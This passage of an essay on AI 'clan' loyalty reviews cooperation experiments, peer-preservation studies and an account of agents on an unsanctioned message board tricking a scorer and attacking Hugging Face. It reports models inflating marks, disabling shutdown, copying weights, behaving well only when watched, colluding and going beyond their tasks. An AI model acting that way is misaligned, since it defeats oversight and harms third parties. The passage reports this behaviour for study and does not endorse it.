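The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for their own benefit. Kundu and colleagues had another AI model search it for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was important to every model, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. As the scores rose, the models more often argued that similar players will choose alike, an argument that appeared in up to 96 per cent of cases. The same evidential reasoning could lead two selfish copies of Ruth to share, even if neither cares about the other.

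It may become more common. The paper cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view evidential reasoning more favourably.

An outsider could easily exploit this kind of cooperation in many models, though, by claiming to resemble them. In one control condition, the researchers told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the score as noise, and when it reached 100 per cent, even DeepSeek cooperated in about a quarter of runs and Gemma in about two-thirds.

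Models also overestimated how similar they were to others. When the similarity score measured how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, they defected almost every time and their average payoff was 1.02. Models reported much greater similarity when they judged each other's answers and explanations themselves, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. A clan that favoured its own members would need to be better at telling them from outsiders.

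A clan also has far more than two members. The models were tested in a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone. The researchers' theory still predicts full cooperation when similarity is above one half, but the models cooperated much less with several other players than with one. This casts doubt on the idea that a million copies of a lawyer would all hold out for the same wage because each expects the others to reason as she does.

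### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested more directly how models respond to being told that the other player is a copy, which is not quite the same as being told that it is 100 per cent similar. In a repeated public goods game, they told four models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. Telling the models that they were playing themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated. Long and Teplica warn that such unconscious discrimination could increase or decrease cooperation between agents, so the result does not establish a general preference for copies.

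Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), whose work Kundu and colleagues cite, tested whether agents cooperate with a copy because it is the same model or because they expect it to reason as they do. They told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the agents expected shared reasoning, not on whether the players were the same model. If this holds more widely, an instance of Portia would cooperate with a rival model that it expected to reason as it does, and might defect against another instance of Portia that it expected to reason differently.

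Instances can also behave alike without knowing whom they face. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models that played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose instructions mentioned only "another player", GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. Two instances of Opus 4.6 might therefore look loyal to each other only because they tend to cooperate with whoever they play.

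A model's developer was the best predictor of how much the model cooperated, but it was a poor guide to how much the developer's next model would cooperate. Between generations, cooperation fell 33-fold in OpenAI's models and rose sevenfold in Google's. Ruth's descendants would keep much of her temperament, but a company can replace a cooperative clan with a competitive one under the same brand.

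### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

Evidential reasoning explains much less when one instance protects another with no reason to expect anything in return. Potter and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, using eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, the model had to mark 20 answers by another AI agent, its peer, and a low score would lead to the peer's shutdown. The researchers chose answers that deserved to fail.

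All eight models sometimes protected the peer, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They inflated its marks, disabled the shutdown, copied its weights to another server, or followed the rules only when they expected monitoring. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models learned about their relationship with the peer from documents they came across during the task.

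Those documents described how well the two agents had worked together and gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The models protected good colleagues more than bad ones, though they sometimes protected bad ones too. The conditions therefore differed in the peer's record as a colleague, not in whether it had the same weights as the model judging it.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong, added a control that kept the history of collaboration the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. They evidently distinguished between the two, because their reports described the human as a person in at least 99.8 per cent of runs and the AI peer as an AI in at least 95.7 per cent.

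Clan loyalty is a poor explanation if models protect a human colleague just as much. The results fit Hanson's expectation of loyal clans less well than his expectation that emulations would identify with their work teams. The replication does not establish why the models protect colleagues, but they may attribute moral standing to anyone they have worked with.

Ordinary training may not remove this behaviour. The researchers tested three training stages of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The model's summed rate of misconduct stayed about the same, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent. Copying the peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, but behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. Developers who tested only for weight copying would have thought their training was working. This was one small model, so larger ones may respond differently.

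### The Hugging Face attack

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness, and an automated scorer would check whether it had succeeded. About 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

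About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. The three concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and about 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the internal model is comparable in scale to Sol and that the agents ran with reduced safeguards.

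The agents divided the work much as a firm would. The founder of the message board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. That agent became a leading organiser and issued about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of a random sample of 30 agents had received work traceable to this organiser. During the attack, other coordinators took over and sent agents into specialised "lanes". Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work, though some agents ignored these signals. One gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

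Having the same weights did not help the agents recognise each other. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board had 429 signed messages. Ruth's clan would need something similar, since a message that sounds like Ruth could have come from any of her copies.

Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Organisers sent recruiters to find agents whose budgets were nearly exhausted and persuade them to try dangerous experiments. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath", meaning it would probably lose any chance of completing its task. This resembles the sacrifices Shulman expected within a superorganism, but most of the volunteers had little left to lose. Many thought they had already spoiled their chances of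 passing. One wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational". This makes *c* close to zero in the rule *w · b > c*, so even slight concern for the others is enough to satisfy it. The agent that first suggested one of these experiments abandoned its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task too high.

A few agents objected to what the others were doing. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the plan. But such objections rarely stopped agents from taking part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its instructions, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

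### Copies, colleagues or a shared problem

Nearly all the attackers came from one model, but clan loyalty is a weak explanation for their cooperation, because contact with the board made much more difference than shared weights did. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, many of them instances of the same models, and only about 1,200 used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack. The comparison is imperfect, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for ways to cheat and so to find the board.

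METR had AI agents sort the motives of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or access | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
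| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

Most of these motives come from the task. Even the wish to help "peers" doesn't necessarily mean loyalty to copies, because the agents used that word for other agents on the board. When they called each other "exact duplicates", they meant agents with the same task. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which would explain why they took orders from strangers.

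Sol's part in the attack gives a little more evidence. Instances of Sol worked alongside a different model, so attackers did not need to have the same weights to join. But Sol instances made up about a tenth of the board users in the main set of transcripts and only about a twentieth of the attackers. They may have been less willing to join, or more of them may have finished before the attack began.

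Shared weights probably made it easier for the agents to work together. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context, and METR suggests this may be because they were similar models with similar tasks. Two of them also appear to have independently invented the same kind of mailbox. But the agents shared mistakes too. They spent much of their effort trying to get past a cheating check that they expected the scorer to run but that OpenAI had never set up.

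The investigation had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read transcripts that were too long for people to read in full. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no specific lie but could not rule one out. The same could happen if one instance of Portia audited another.

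A shared problem and a way to discuss it explain most of what has happened so far. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the habit is not limited to one clan. A better test of clan loyalty would run the same tasks with a message board shared by several developers' models. If instances helped their copies more than equally useful outsiders, that would be evidence of loyalty.

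### When one agent's conduct restricts the rest

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it. This stopped every instance, including the many that had never joined the board. It was a stricter form of collective liability than the higher interest rates Ruth's siblings faced after one of them kept a lender's money. The reasoning is similar, since the instances that stayed out had the same weights as the attackers and might have joined if they had found the board.

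A developer could also restrict its models more broadly. For example, if one agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, the developer might pause all of its most capable models, including those with different weights.

A lender that reacted this way to one bad debt would stop lending to the best lawyers of every clan. That can make sense when nobody knows how widely a fault is shared, but it weakens the link between a clan's conduct and its reputation, because a well-behaved clan would lose its credit along with the clan that cheated.

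The threat of higher interest rates gave Ruth's siblings a reason to pay for inspectors. An AI instance has no income to protect, and nothing in the July transcripts suggests that the threat of withdrawal led agents to restrain each other. METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried. Some said reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

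OpenAI lost the use of the internal model when it was deactivated, so OpenAI has the incentive to do the policing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans for stronger isolation, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and changes to how the company trains its models. Ruth's clan could hire the inspectors, but unlike OpenAI, it could not retrain every member at once.
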